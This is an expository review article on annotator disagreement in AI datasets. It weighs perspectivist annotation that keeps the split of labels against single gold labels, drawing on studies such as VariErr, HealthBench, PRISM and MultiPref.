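# Perspectivist annotation versus a single ground truth in training and overseeing AI

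## Two views of disagreement among annotators

Many AI systems learn from labels, which are judgments people attach to examples, such as whether a comment is toxic, whether a scan shows a tumour, or which of two replies is better. The people who supply labels, called annotators or raters, often disagree. Dataset builders usually respond with aggregation, using a rule such as majority vote to turn several annotators' labels into one. They record the result as the gold label, the single answer that counts as correct for that item. Perspectivism is the view that some of the disagreement is legitimate, and that data, training and evaluation should preserve it.

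Suppose ten annotators judge whether an AI reply is acceptable. A user has asked how to get their elderly father to take his blood-pressure tablets, and the reply suggests, among other things, crushing one into his dinner without telling him. Seven mark it acceptable and three mark it unacceptable.

The split could be due to mistakes. Some of the seven may have skimmed the reply and missed the line about the dinner, or some of the three may have pressed the wrong button. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of the field, cites a study in which annotators gave inconsistent responses around 25% of the time across four language tasks, though some of that may be real indecision over close calls. The question could also be ambiguous, since "acceptable" might mean medically sound or fit to send to a customer. Or all ten may have read the reply and the question the same way but differ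 in their values, here over whether it is all right to deceive a father for his own good. *We Need to Consider Disagreement in Evaluation* (Basile, Fell and colleagues, 2021) similarly sorts the sources of disagreement into the person, the item and the context at the moment of labelling.

The count alone is weak evidence for which explanation is right. If the reply is acceptable and each annotator independently judges such questions correctly 80% of the time, exactly seven of ten will approve it in about 20% of cases. If annotators make no mistakes and 70% of the population approves on principle, exactly seven of ten will approve it in about 27% of cases. Distinguishing the two situations requires more information, such as the annotators' reasons or a second round of answers from the same people.

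### The case for a single truth

Some questions plainly have an answer. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, is a critic of the single-truth assumption, yet she grants that it makes sense where people largely agree, as on whether an image contains a bird or what the capital of Italy is. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, give the assumption its clearest statistical form. Each label is a true value plus an error:

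Yᵢⱼₜ = μⱼ + εᵢⱼₜ, with εᵢⱼₜ = βⱼ + ρᵢ + σᵢⱼₜ

Here μⱼ is the true label of item j, and Yᵢⱼₜ is annotator i's answer on occasion t. The error consists of the item's difficulty (βⱼ), the annotator's stable tendency (ρᵢ) and a momentary part (σᵢⱼₜ). An annotator without medical knowledge who twice rejects the true claim that vitamin D deficiency can raise the risk of fractures shows a stable tendency. One who agrees on Monday that Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth is, but denies it on Tuesday, has had a momentary lapse.

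When annotators' errors are independent, they largely cancel. If nine annotators are each right 80% of the time, their majority is correct about 98% of the time. Someone who accepts the same assumptions has strong reason to side with the seven in the seven-to-three split. Starting from even odds, each approval multiplies the odds that the reply is acceptable by four (0.8 divided by 0.2) and each rejection divides them by four, so a margin of four votes leaves odds of 256 to 1 that it is acceptable.

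Averaging cancels only errors that differ between people. Adding annotators reduces the effect of ρ and σ, but β stays in the average however many people answer. If the line about the dinner sits at the bottom of a long reply, all seven may have missed it for the same reason, and the odds of 256 to 1 no longer hold. Nor do they hold if one of the three is a pharmacist who knows that some slow-release tablets are dangerous when crushed. More refined versions of the single-truth approach, beginning with the Dawid–Skene model of 1979, therefore estimate how reliable each annotator is before combining the votes.

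A defender of the single truth can treat an ambiguous question as a fault in the question. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) defines noise as unwanted variation that obscures an item's true label, and observes that a team can generally remove it by correcting mistakes or clarifying the task. Clashing values can also be irrelevant, because a developer may want labels that apply a policy it has already settled. *Perspectivist approaches to natural language processing* (Frenda, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2024) calls this prescriptive annotation, which discourages annotators from using their own opinions. If the developer's policy forbids advice to medicate people secretly, the reply fails regardless of how seven out of ten people feel about it.

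A single ground truth is also practical, because training a model requires a target and testing whether a tool improves people's judgment requires a definition of better judgment. Even Basile and colleagues, who want to stop evaluating against a single truth, credit this practice with making automated evaluation possible and speeding up model development.

### The case for keeping the answers apart

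Perspectivist researchers usually trace their approach to *Truth Is a Lie* (2015), in which Aroyo and Welty asked workers which medical relation a sentence expressed between two highlighted terms. One sentence linked gadolinium agents, given to patients with kidney failure, to the disease nephrogenic systemic fibrosis. Some workers chose "cause" and others "side effect". Both readings are reasonable, and most experts could not make the distinction from the sentence either. Workers all agreed about a sentence that called antibiotics the first-line treatment for typhus, but they disagreed a lot about one that described spraying DDT against typhus-carrying insects while antibiotics were scarce. The amount of disagreement thus reflected how clearly a sentence expressed any relation, and a majority vote discards that information.

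Aroyo and Welty also question the advice to clarify the task, because they found that detailed guidelines remove disagreement by forcing annotators into choices they may not think valid. One set of guidelines told annotators to treat geographic relations as fixed, so they had to label a sentence about Monica Lewinsky getting away from the chaos of the capital as locating her in the capital.

Their boldest claim, that truth outside mathematics is entirely relative, is unnecessary to their argument and hard to reconcile with the rest of the article. They report that medical experts tended to mark relations that a sentence did not express, because they knew the relations were true. They also report that their metrics are more than 90% effective at identifying low-quality workers. Both findings make sense only if some readings are wrong.

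The word perspectivism comes from a later group, Basile, Cabitza and colleagues. In *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (2021), they place tasks on a spectrum from subjective to objective, where no task fully reaches either end, and argue that agreement can be low where few people expect it. For example, pathologists grading ovarian cancer slides reached a chance-corrected agreement of only 0.25, where 1 would be perfect. In a conference paper of the same title, Cabitza, Campagner and Basile (2023) add a study in which 13 radiologists diagnosed 427 images. No radiologist agreed with the majority on more than 89% of cases. Cabitza and colleagues conclude that a majority label can represent almost none of the people who helped to make it.

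The radiologist example is weaker evidence for perspectivism than it appears, because the single-truth model predicts the same pattern equally well. If each scan has a right answer and each radiologist is a good but fallible reader, then each will depart from the majority on a fair number of images, and the majority will be more accurate than any of them. The gadolinium sentence is better evidence, since the reasons for both answers remain sound when examined.

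Plank's term "human label variation", which much of the field now uses, refers to differences between labels that come from ambiguity, judgment or values rather than from mistakes such as attention slips. She prefers "variation" because "disagreement" suggests that two views cannot both hold. She argues that ignoring this variation does damage at every stage, since datasets record one answer, training optimizes models for that answer, and evaluations reward it. The term only describes the differences, so a person could accept it and still choose labels by majority vote. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) notes that perspectivists go further by asking for methods that preserve the differences.

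Perspectivism has a weak and a strong form. Both start from disaggregated labels, meaning that the dataset keeps each annotator's labels separately. As Frenda and colleagues define them, weak perspectivism only collects and analyses these labels, while strong perspectivism also uses them to train or evaluate models. In the tablet case, a weak perspectivist would record who the three dissenters were and study how they differed from the other annotators. A strong perspectivist would also train a model on the split itself, perhaps as a soft label of 0.7 and 0.3 (the share of annotators choosing each option), and test the model against it.

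Researchers use the term "weak perspectivism" in slightly different ways. Cabitza and colleagues allow weak perspectivists to combine the labels into one at the end, and even include meetings where experts reach a single position, as long as everyone could speak. *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) also says that weak perspectivism still produces one aggregated label. On that reading, weak perspectivism is hard to distinguish from careful single-truth practice, and the serious dispute is over training and evaluation.

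### Constructed, but not arbitrary

Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026) challenge the single truth more generally. In *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, they argue that every ground truth, meaning the reference data used to train and test a model, is a human construction. Their claim covers physical measurements as well as opinions. One catalogue of craters on Mars counted an impact as fresh only if there were images from before and after it, so some fresh craters were probably labelled as not fresh. In another project, a model sorted Martian terrain into 14 types with 74% accuracy. The investigators then merged the types into 5 classes, and a newly trained model reached 92%. A well-known mushroom dataset grouped species of unknown edibility with the poisonous ones, with no record of which species were unknown.

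Högberg and colleagues conclude that reliability is "situated", meaning that a dataset is reliable for a particular context of use, which its makers should specify. They want researchers to report their choices and, where possible, to build several ground truths for the same problem and compare the results. They respond to the objection that this is a lot of work by arguing that it is necessary to use ground truths properly.

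They concede that the process has arbitrary aspects "to some degree", but they do not argue that all of it is arbitrary. People choose the question, the categories and the instruments, but the right answer then depends on the facts, such as whether a crater appeared between two photographs. The choices also depend on what the labels are for. Counting an unknown mushroom as poisonous is sensible because mistaking a poisonous one for an edible one can kill someone, though no purpose of that sort would justify labelling a death cap edible. Similarly, whether 5 terrain classes are enough depends on what someone landing a rover needs to tell apart.

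The argument supports perspectivism less than it might seem to. A dataset with ten separate labels per item is just as constructed as one with a single label, because somebody recruited the ten annotators and wrote the options they chose from. And a constructed standard can still have one correct application, as the developer's policy on secret medication does.

### Where the disagreement enters AI training

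In learning from human feedback, annotators compare or score a model's replies, and developers adjust the model towards the preferred ones. Annotators often disagree. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *Diverging Preferences* that annotators disagreed over which reply was better in about 39% of the pairs in one dataset and 24% in another. Factors such as length, complexity or an underspecified prompt influenced more than three quarters of the disagreements.

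Developers train a reward model on human preferences so that it can score any reply in place of the annotators. The scores then guide the training of the main model. If the labels left out a minority's view, the reward model cannot recover it.

An overseer is the person or model that judges an AI's work, with or without assistance. Researchers run experiments, including a design called sandwiching, to learn which kinds of assistance make overseers more accurate. They measure accuracy by scoring the overseer against a set of gold labels, so they too must decide whether an item can have more than one correct label.

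Pluralistic alignment aims to make AI systems serve people with different values and preferences. It depends on who gave the feedback as well as how developers combined it. Högberg and colleagues recall that the researchers who aligned a version of GPT-3 with the help of 40 contractors warned that the contractors were not representative of the people the model would affect.

### What a mistaken choice costs

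Treating a contested question as settled erases minority views. If the same three of ten annotators dissent for the same reason on a thousand items, they cast 30% of the votes but, under majority voting, determine none of the gold labels. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) points to evidence that aggregated judgments agree disproportionately with white annotators. Dissent can also be lost before anyone votes. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Kapania and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers, describes crowdworkers who suppress their own judgment because they can lose pay for departing from the requester's instructions. The review openly advocates plural annotation, but the mechanism is easy to believe, and it means that high agreement in a dataset does not always show that the annotators agreed.

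Treating a settled question as contested preserves annotators' errors. For *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024), four annotators labeled 500 pairs of sentences by whether the first made the second true, false or neither, and explained each label. At least a month later, the same people judged all the explanations, including their own. In one pair, the first sentence said that a newspaper insert might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents, and the second said that inserts can cost as much as $5. The annotators had given one vote for "true", two for "neither" and one for "false", which a soft label would have recorded as 25%, 50% and 25%. On the second look, the annotators who had chosen "true" and "false" both rejected their own answers.

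Annotators rejected a label of their own in this way on 188 of the 500 items. Yet an average of 1.5 different labels per item remained after the check, so the data contained both real variation and error. Weber-Genzel and colleagues drew the items from a pool they knew to be divisive, so the rates would presumably be lower elsewhere.

Screening out careless annotators beforehand is of limited help. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) reports that many spammers are indistinguishable from genuine annotators on tasks where opinions vary. Standard filters are designed to catch random answers, but a spammer who always gives the most common answer agrees fairly well with other annotators.

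Discarding individual labels is harder to undo than keeping them. A team that keeps every annotator's labels can still take a majority vote later or remove labels that a second look shows to be wrong, but if it keeps only the gold label, it cannot find out who dissented. This is a good reason to adopt at least weak perspectivism wherever items already have several labels. Extra labels cost money, however, and Aroyo and Welty wrote in 2015 that more than 90% of the examples in a dataset were commonly seen by only one annotator. The argument also doesn't settle the case for strong perspectivism, because a developer who has kept every label must still choose what the model learns from them.

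## Deciding whether a task has one right answer

Whether to use one answer or several depends on why people disagree. Apart from careless mistakes, there are four common reasons: experts may not yet know a fact, the question may have more than one meaning, people may differ in values or taste, or they may differ over how to apply a standard that someone else is entitled to set.

### Which disagreements leave room for one label

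Suppose a team asks ten cardiologists whether a new drug prevents strokes, before anyone has run a large trial, and seven say yes. The drug either lowers the rate of strokes in a given group of patients or it doesn't, so their disagreement reflects uncertainty about a single answer, and a good enough trial would show that some of the ten were wrong. A dataset can record the answer as a probability or as "not yet known", and the team should expect to replace that entry once trial results are available. It would be a mistake to train a model to tell some users that the drug works and others that it doesn't, depending on which cardiologists they resemble.

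The vote share is also a poor estimate of the probability. If all seven rely on the same small study, their agreement counts as roughly one piece of evidence. If each is only 55% confident, a label of 70% overstates the group's confidence.

When experts disagree about a factual question, they are often also disagreeing about definitions or about which mistakes are worse. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, cite research in which pathologists reading breast biopsies reached 75% agreement overall but only 48% on borderline cases of atypia, meaning abnormal-looking cells. Whether a patch of tissue will turn into cancer is a factual question with one right answer. But where "atypia" begins is partly a convention, and a cautious pathologist may use the word sooner because a missed cancer is worse than an unnecessary follow-up.

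Each meaning of an ambiguous question may have its own answer. *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition* (Yung, Ignatev and colleagues, 2026) studied how people connect neighbouring passages of text. In one extract from a novel, a man lowers a window, and the next sentence mentions heavy rain and his annoyance at having no umbrella. One annotator took the link to be "even though it was raining", while another took the two events to be simultaneous. This ambiguity is in the text, so a model that will process such texts should learn that both readings are possible. If the ambiguity is in the instructions instead, the team can rewrite them and record one label.

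Rewriting has a drawback when people understand a concept but cannot define it exactly. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* retells the story of researchers who defined categories of television violence so tightly that their coders agreed, but the scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

Borgohain and Mariathas offer some evidence that repairing a question reduces disagreement. They analysed HealthBench, a dataset in which physicians judge whether AI replies to health questions meet stated criteria, and where physicians split on 22.5% of cases. The odds of a split were 2.55 times as high when context was missing or phrasing was ambiguous, which would turn a 20% chance into about 39%. Physicians split no more often on questions where medicine itself is uncertain than on questions with no uncertainty (an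 odds ratio of 1.01), presumably because they can agree that a reply should admit the uncertainty. Repairing questions would have a limited effect, though, since missing context and ambiguous phrasing explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

The case for keeping several labels is clearest when a task depends on values or taste. Chew and colleagues imagine asking two annotators, on two occasions, whether "You're being ridiculous" is offensive. One says yes both times and the other says no, because they draw the line in different places. No further information about the sentence would show that either was mistaken.

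People who disagree on a moral question have no trial or measurement that they would all accept as decisive, and a dataset builder has no special authority to decide for them. That is reason enough to keep their answers separate, even if some philosophers are right that moral questions have true answers and a moral dispute is just another unsettled question of fact.

Sometimes a person or institution has the authority to decide which answer is right. An employer can forbid jokes in its customer emails, a legislature can define what counts as an advertisement, and a platform can publish rules on nudity. Annotation should then be prescriptive, and one label is appropriate. In *Structured Disagreement in Health-Literacy Annotation* (Kellert, Kondury and colleagues, 2026), students scored 6,323 answers about COVID-19 from people in Ecuador and Peru against guidance from the World Health Organization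 and national health ministries. The correct score did not depend on a student's own opinion about reusing masks, and it would change if a ministry revised its guidance.

Kellert and colleagues nevertheless conclude that such data require strong perspectivism. They found that the question accounted for about 34% of the variance in scores and the annotator for about 1%, and they infer that the task produces the disagreement. But scores would differ between questions even if the annotators agreed perfectly, because respondents find some questions harder. A better reason to keep the separate labels is their finding that urban respondents outscored rural ones on the questions where annotators agreed most, but rural respondents did better where agreement was moderate. A researcher who saw only combined scores would miss that the urban-rural comparison depends on how reliably people can apply the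 standard.

The authority to set a standard also has limits. An employer can decide which emails are acceptable to send, but not what its customers find funny. Even when a single label is justified, it need not be the one most annotators chose. If seven annotators misread the employer's rule and three apply it correctly, the correct label is the one the three chose.

Many tasks mix these cases. The question about crushing a blood-pressure tablet into a father's dinner combines a fact (whether crushing that tablet is dangerous), a vague word ("acceptable"), a moral issue (deceiving him) and possibly a company policy. A team can ask about each part separately and record one answer on safety and several on deception.

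### Testing the disagreement

Recruiting more annotators, asking the same annotators again, or asking them for their reasons can help a team see what kind of disagreement its annotators have.

Using more annotators rules out chance as the cause of a split. If each annotator has an 80% chance of approving an acceptable reply, panels of ten will often give it seven approvals, but only about 1% of panels of 100 will give it 70 or fewer. Weber-Genzel and colleagues describe an earlier project that collected 100 labels for each of about 3,000 items on which the original annotators had not agreed well. The disagreement persisted on most of the items. A large panel rules out little besides chance, though, because a badly worded question or a widespread misconception could also divide 100 people 70 to 30.

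Asking annotators the same question again separates momentary slips from settled answers. If the three people who rejected the tablet reply had each made a slip that happens 20% of the time, there would be a 0.8% chance of all three rejecting it again. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated the similarity of pairs of AI responses on a five-point scale and later rated some pairs again in reverse order. Their overall rating was the same in 16 of 24 cases and never changed by more than one point. A one-point difference between two people on that scale is therefore weak evidence that they judge the pair differently.

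People can also be consistent about one part of a task and not another. *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026) compared readings of three Sumerian myths that one expert produced months apart. The expert divided the texts in much the same places each time but gave the segments different labels. A single reader's results prove little in general, but they suggest testing each part of a complicated task separately for consistency, though a consistent answer can still be wrong.

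Annotators' reasons are more informative. *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (2025) reports that annotators who gave the same type of reason were highly likely to choose the same label, so most of the disagreement came from how they reasoned. Reasons can also show that a question is ambiguous. In *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI*, Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe (2023) asked people to explain their judgments of whether one sentence followed from another. Annotators often disagreed because they were judging different parts of the content. Agreement on a label can also hide different reasons, as it did in roughly 13% of their data.

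Whether annotators change their answers after hearing each other's reasons also helps show whether the task has one right answer. If a pharmacist explains that the tablet releases a dangerous dose when crushed, the other annotators will probably change their answers. But if a dissenter explains that deceiving a parent is disrespectful, the others may find this reasonable and still approve the reply.

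An unsettled fact and a clash of values can produce the same results on all three tests. Cardiologists who disagree about a new drug may still disagree when more of them are asked, repeat their answers, and give reasons that their colleagues respect. Statistics computed from the labels cannot tell the two cases apart, so a team has to ask what would make someone give up their answer. A cardiologist who doubts the drug can name a trial result that would change their mind, while someone who objects to deceiving a father usually cannot name a measurement that would.

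### VariErr: asking people to check their own answers

Weber-Genzel and colleagues built VariErr, a dataset of 500 sentence pairs, by having annotators explain their labels and later review the explanations. The four annotators, all trained in linguistics, could choose more than one label for a pair, and they wrote 1,933 one-sentence explanations. They later judged whether each explanation made sense for its label, without seeing who had written it or having to agree with one another. A label counted as an error only if none of the annotators who had chosen it endorsed their own explanation for it.

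Some errors were obvious. For one pair of sentences, about Jesuits who had made little effort to convert people in Asia, an annotator marked the second sentence as true and gave the explanation "the speaker does not understand", which seems to belong to another pair. All four annotators rejected the explanation, including the one who wrote it.

The table counts each distinct label once per item and corrects agreement for chance.

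| Labels kept | Distinct labels | Labels per item | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| All first-round labels | 878 | 1.76 | 0.35 |
| Those the annotators still endorsed | 749 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| Those most of the other annotators endorsed | 642 | 1.28 | 0.69 |

By the study's definition, 129 of the 878 labels, or about 15%, were errors. The 188 items out of 500 must include some where an annotator rejected an explanation but the label was kept because of someone else's explanation. Agreement rose partly because removing labels that colleagues reject is bound to increase agreement among the rest.

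The two checks can conflict. In the pair about newspaper inserts costing 5 or 6 cents, the annotator who had answered "false" later rejected that answer, but two of the other three accepted it. Weber-Genzel and colleagues let the annotator's own verdict decide. This makes sense if the aim is to find mistakes without outvoting minorities, because letting the other annotators decide could amount to majority rule. But the method will miss some errors, namely those that annotators sincerely endorse. An annotator who has just read three other explanations may also give way to them without having been wrong. Hiding the names reduces that pressure but doesn't remove it.

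Judging annotators' explanations for their labels caught slightly more errors than counting their votes. When Weber-Genzel and colleagues ranked labels by how few of the four annotators had chosen them, 42 of the 100 most suspect labels were errors. When they ranked labels by the other annotators' judgments of the explanations, 47 were errors. Ranking by votes from 100 crowdworkers yielded only 35, and a random list would have contained about 15. The checking was slow, though, with the two rounds taking each annotator about 41 hours, or roughly 20 minutes of labour per item.

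### A statistical diagnostic

Chew and colleagues tried to determine from the same data whether the task has one truth or several. They extend their classical model, in which each item j has a single true label μⱼ, by giving each annotator i a separate truth for each item:

μᵢⱼ = μⱼ + δᵢⱼ

The new term δᵢⱼ is a stable difference in how that person interprets the item. The ordinary sources of error remain, so a person can still give a label that is wrong by their own standard. Someone who considers sarcasm offensive but regularly fails to notice it makes errors even under the extended model.

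The two models need different definitions of a mistake. Under the classical model, Chew and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if it departed from the consensus, and ambiguous items had about nine times the odds of a wrong answer. Under the individual model, they counted an answer as wrong if the person who gave it later rejected it, and ambiguity lowered the odds by about a third. They take this to mean that people regard their answers to ambiguous items as coherent even when others disagree. The first result is less impressive than it looks, because they identified ambiguous items from the pattern of annotations, and items that divide people will have more answers that depart from the consensus.

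Their diagnostic uses the second round of VariErr, in which every annotator judged every explanation. It models the log-odds that judge k accepts the label that annotator i gave to item j:

log-odds = α + labellerᵢ + judgeₖ + itemⱼ + pairᵢₖ

The pair term is positive when a particular judge accepts a particular annotator's reasoning more often than the other terms predict. If variation between items is much larger than the rest, some items are hard for everybody, which favours a single truth. If variation between labellers and between pairs is much larger than variation between items, this suggests that groups of people share an interpretation, which favours individual truths.

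The table gives the variances that Chew and colleagues estimated. The last column converts each variance into the chance that a judge accepts a label at one standard deviation below and above the average, with everything else held at its average.

| Source of variation | Variance | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Item | 0.94 | 78% to 96% |
| Judge | 1.16 | 76% to 97% |
| Labeller | 0.02 | 89% to 92% |
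| Labeller–judge pair | 0.23 | 86% to 94% |

Chew and colleagues conclude that VariErr fits individual truths better. Their criterion doesn't support this, since the item variance is about four times the pair variance and far larger than the labeller variance. The judge variance is the largest, but it may only reflect that some judges are stricter than others. The pair effect is also hard to interpret, because the four annotators form sixteen pairs, and in four of these a person judges their own explanations. Some of the effect may therefore come from people approving their own reasoning. The results look more like a mixture, which Chew and colleagues expect to be common.

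They acknowledge that the diagnostic provides evidence, not proof. Two annotators may agree because they learned the same shortcut, or because both are experts and the others are novices. The diagnostic would be more convincing with dozens of annotators, but few datasets contain the necessary information. In HealthBench, for example, differences in physicians' leniency accounted for 2.4% of the variance in judgments, and differences between criteria accounted for 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% combined physicians' stable views of particular cases with momentary inconsistency, and Borgohain and Mariathas could not separate the two. A team that wants to use this approach should have some people judge the same items twice.

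### Answers that express no preference

Both models assume that an annotator has some answer in mind. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is often false in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It draws on a 1964 study by the political scientist Philip Converse, who found that people's answers to the same political questions at different times were only weakly correlated. Many respondents apparently had no opinion and answered because they were asked. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes.

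Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish non-attitudes from preferences that people construct on the spot from whatever consideration comes to mind. They separate both from failures of the rating process, such as a misunderstood task, and from genuine preferences, which should stay fairly stable when someone repeats or rewords the question.

They looked for all four in PRISM, a dataset of people's scores for AI replies. In 44 cases, the same person had given the same reply to the same prompt scores at least 15 points apart. They classified 25 of these as non-attitudes. For example, one annotator had scored the same greeting, a reply to "Hello", at 10, 50 and 100. They classified another 14 as constructed preferences, such as scores of 87 and 54 for a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. That annotator may have seen the answer as balanced one time and evasive the other.

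The 25 cases are 57% of a set that the researchers had already selected for inconsistency, so the figure doesn't show that most ratings are non-attitudes. The classification also depends on their view that a greeting gives people nothing to have a preference about, but carelessness would explain the greeting scores equally well. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistency persists among annotators who pass attention checks. The distinction hardly matters to someone building a dataset, because neither careless scores nor non-attitudes are worth keeping.

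A second dataset, PluriHarms, gives a better idea of how common the problem is. Annotators rated the harmfulness of prompts that had the same meaning but different wording. The ratings differed by no more than 15 points out of 100 in 71% of comparisons, and by more than 30 points in 17%. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

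This is a problem for perspectivism. If someone might equally have answered 10, 50 or 100, the one number recorded in the dataset contains no information about that person, and a model that learns to predict it has learned noise. Averaging works better, provided the errors don't lean in the same direction. Ghafouri and colleagues found that they may. The more inconsistent half of the PluriHarms annotators rated prompts about 13 points less harmful on average than the other half did, and removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

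Removing inconsistent annotators may not be an improvement. An annotator who rates almost everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so filtering may keep strict people rather than careful ones. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether it would produce better reward models.

A non-attitude can also look like a stable habit. Yung and colleagues found two annotators who chose "no relation" unusually often. This looked like a personal bias, but a model trained to predict individual annotators could not reproduce it well. On inspection, the two had often chosen that label when a passage was hard to interpret. An "I don't know" option would help separate such cases, although Yung and colleagues worry that crowdworkers might use it to avoid work. Repeated labeling can also miss differences in how annotators understand the question. Someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative"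 will be perfectly consistent, but will be answering a different question from someone who takes it to mean "emotionally supportive". Only asking for their reasons is likely to reveal this.

### Sincerity, truth and relativism

Valette (2024), in *What Does Perspectivism Mean?*, makes the more basic criticism that perspectivists confuse sincerity with truth. He argues that an annotator's honest answer is evidence about the annotator and should not be called a truth about the text. His main target is Aroyo and Welty's "new theory of truth", which he considers a misuse of the term because most of their argument concerns annotation methods. He compares the perspectivist outlook to the postmodern idea that there are many equal truths, and warns that this idea encourages pseudoscience and post-truth politics. He grants, however, that perspectivists are not proposing alternative scientific truths.

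Valette adds that once sincerity is the goal, it is hard to know where to stop. Cabitza and colleagues recommend recruiting annotators with varied origins, cultures and skills. If those matter, Valette asks, why not also record whether the annotator was tired, hungry or worried about the future?

Valette is right about questions of fact. Ten sincere opinions about a drug are not ten truths about it. But sometimes a developer wants to know a fact about people. If the question is whether a comment offends its readers, a reader's sincere report of being offended is the right kind of evidence, and a majority label would hide the fact that, say, 30% of readers found it offensive. There is also a principled limit on which differences to preserve. Hunger and tiredness matter when they cause answers that the annotator would not repeat. A second round of annotation can detect many of those, whereas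 a stable difference that comes from someone's culture or expertise would still appear.

The charge of relativism also depends on what relativism involves. Pérez Navarro (2022), in *Equal Validity or Nonneutrality?*, denies that relativists must regard all views as equally valid. He argues that this idea conflicts with another thesis critics attribute to relativists, that nobody can compare such views from neutral ground, because declaring them all equal would seem to require that ground. Perspectivists can avoid the debate altogether, because keeping several answers to a question of values requires no general theory of truth. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* recommends preserving disagreement on subjective tasks but explicitly rejects the view that all annotators' responses are equally valid, since every dataset contains some noise.

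Valette also criticises perspectivists for objecting to the loss of annotators' opinions while leaving their working conditions in place. He describes annotation as repetitive, badly paid production-line labour. Some of the variation that perspectivists want to preserve may therefore come from exhaustion. Exhaustion may also cause errors in majority labels, so this doesn't favour a single truth, but dataset builders should look at pay and workload before treating disagreement as a difference of perspective. Valette would prefer fewer, broader judgments that give people time to think, or texts that already carry their authors' own labels, such as reviews with ratings. These labels remove the need for an annotator only where the developer wants to know the author's opinion. A two-star rating shows what the reviewer thought of a film, but not whether the review would offend the film's makers.

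## Collecting labels so that disagreement can be seen

A team that wants to preserve legitimate disagreement can still lose it while collecting labels, for instance by recruiting annotators who think alike or by using a form with no option that matches some annotators' views.

### Who is in the pool

Xu, Santosh and Plank, in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, compare building a dataset of preferences to running a survey. The team should decide whose views it wants and then recruit people to match, because online labour platforms won't do this for it. Fleisig and colleagues note that American workers on Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, are disproportionately young and white. They also warn that a few workers can supply most of a dataset, and recommend capping the number of labels per person. Outsiders can rarely check any of this for large language models, because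 their developers almost entirely stopped reporting annotators' backgrounds after 2022.

The right pool of annotators depends on the question. Pharmacists are better placed than a random sample of the public to judge whether a tablet is safe to crush, but they have no special standing on whether it is all right to deceive a father. Demographic quotas also have limits. Fleisig and colleagues cite research on hate speech in which people's social media habits and their views on whether toxic content is a problem greatly helped predict their labels, while gender and education did not. A team that can guess which attitude will divide people should recruit annotators who differ in that attitude.

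In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) measured how much the choice of annotator pool matters. The main dataset, MultiPref, has 10,461 comparisons between replies from six AI models, each judged by two crowdworkers and two screened experts. The two experts disagreed on 50.1% of the comparisons. When a pool's two members disagree, the "majority" label depends on a tie-breaking rule, so Jha concentrated on the 2,885 comparisons where the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowdworkers. Even there, the experts and the crowdworkers gave different labels 23.6% of the time and chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time.

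These figures don't establish that experts and crowdworkers want different things. Suppose that everyone in both pools independently picks the better reply 82% of the time. Two people from the same pool would then both be right on 67% of items and both be wrong on 3%. When the expert pair and the crowdworker pair are each unanimous, they would pick opposite winners about 9% of the time. A second pair of experts on each item would have shown how much of the difference comes from expertise. Jha reports that three LLM judges (language models that rate the outputs of other models) agreed with the crowd majority 4 to 7 percentage points more often than with the expert majority. That may reflect a real difference in what the two pools want, but it could also happen if the experts were less consistent.

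Despite the disagreements, both pools ranked the six models in the same order. The two pools in a second dataset, MT-Bench, also agreed on the order of a different six models. Much of the disagreement cancels out when a model's score is an average over thousands of comparisons. Switching pools moved the MultiPref models' win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 points, while the top and bottom models were about 20 points apart. Jha calculates that two models less than 4.3 points apart have at least a 5% chance of swapping ranks when the pool changes. The closest pair, 0.8 points apart, had a 38% chance.

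Larger rankings should be less stable, because fitting more models into the same range of win rates leaves smaller gaps between them. Jha had no ranking of ten models to test and had to extrapolate. If ten models were evenly spaced over the same range, the chance of at least one swap would be 86%, and with twenty it would be nearly certain. Jha trusts the formula behind these estimates because it gives 28% for six models, the same result as resampling the real data. But the formula's 28% assumes even spacing. With the real models' uneven gaps, it gives roughly 60%, so it may overstate the risk for ten models too.

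The choice of annotators therefore matters less to someone who only needs to rank a few models. If the win rates are more than about five points apart, experts and crowdworkers will probably produce the same order, and it is safest to treat closer models as tied. The choice still matters for uses that depend on individual labels, such as checking whether an LLM judge gave the right answer on a particular item. A minority may also consistently prefer the second-placed model, which a stable ranking would not show.

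### How many people rate each item

Annotation projects typically collect three to five ratings per item. If 70% of a population would approve a reply and 30% would reject it, three randomly chosen raters will all agree 37% of the time, making the item look uncontroversial. Ten raters will all agree only 3% of the time. The standard error of the estimated split is about 26 percentage points with three raters, 14 with ten and 5 with a hundred.

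Extra raters cost money that could pay for more items. If a team collects K ratings on each of N items, and different people supply them, the uncertainty in the average score is roughly:

variance = (variation between items) / N + (variation between raters) / (N × K)

With a fixed budget, N × K is constant, so the second term doesn't change. The first term shrinks as N grows, so the best way to estimate an average is to collect one rating on each of many items. But measuring how people disagree about a particular item requires a large K, and adding more items doesn't help.

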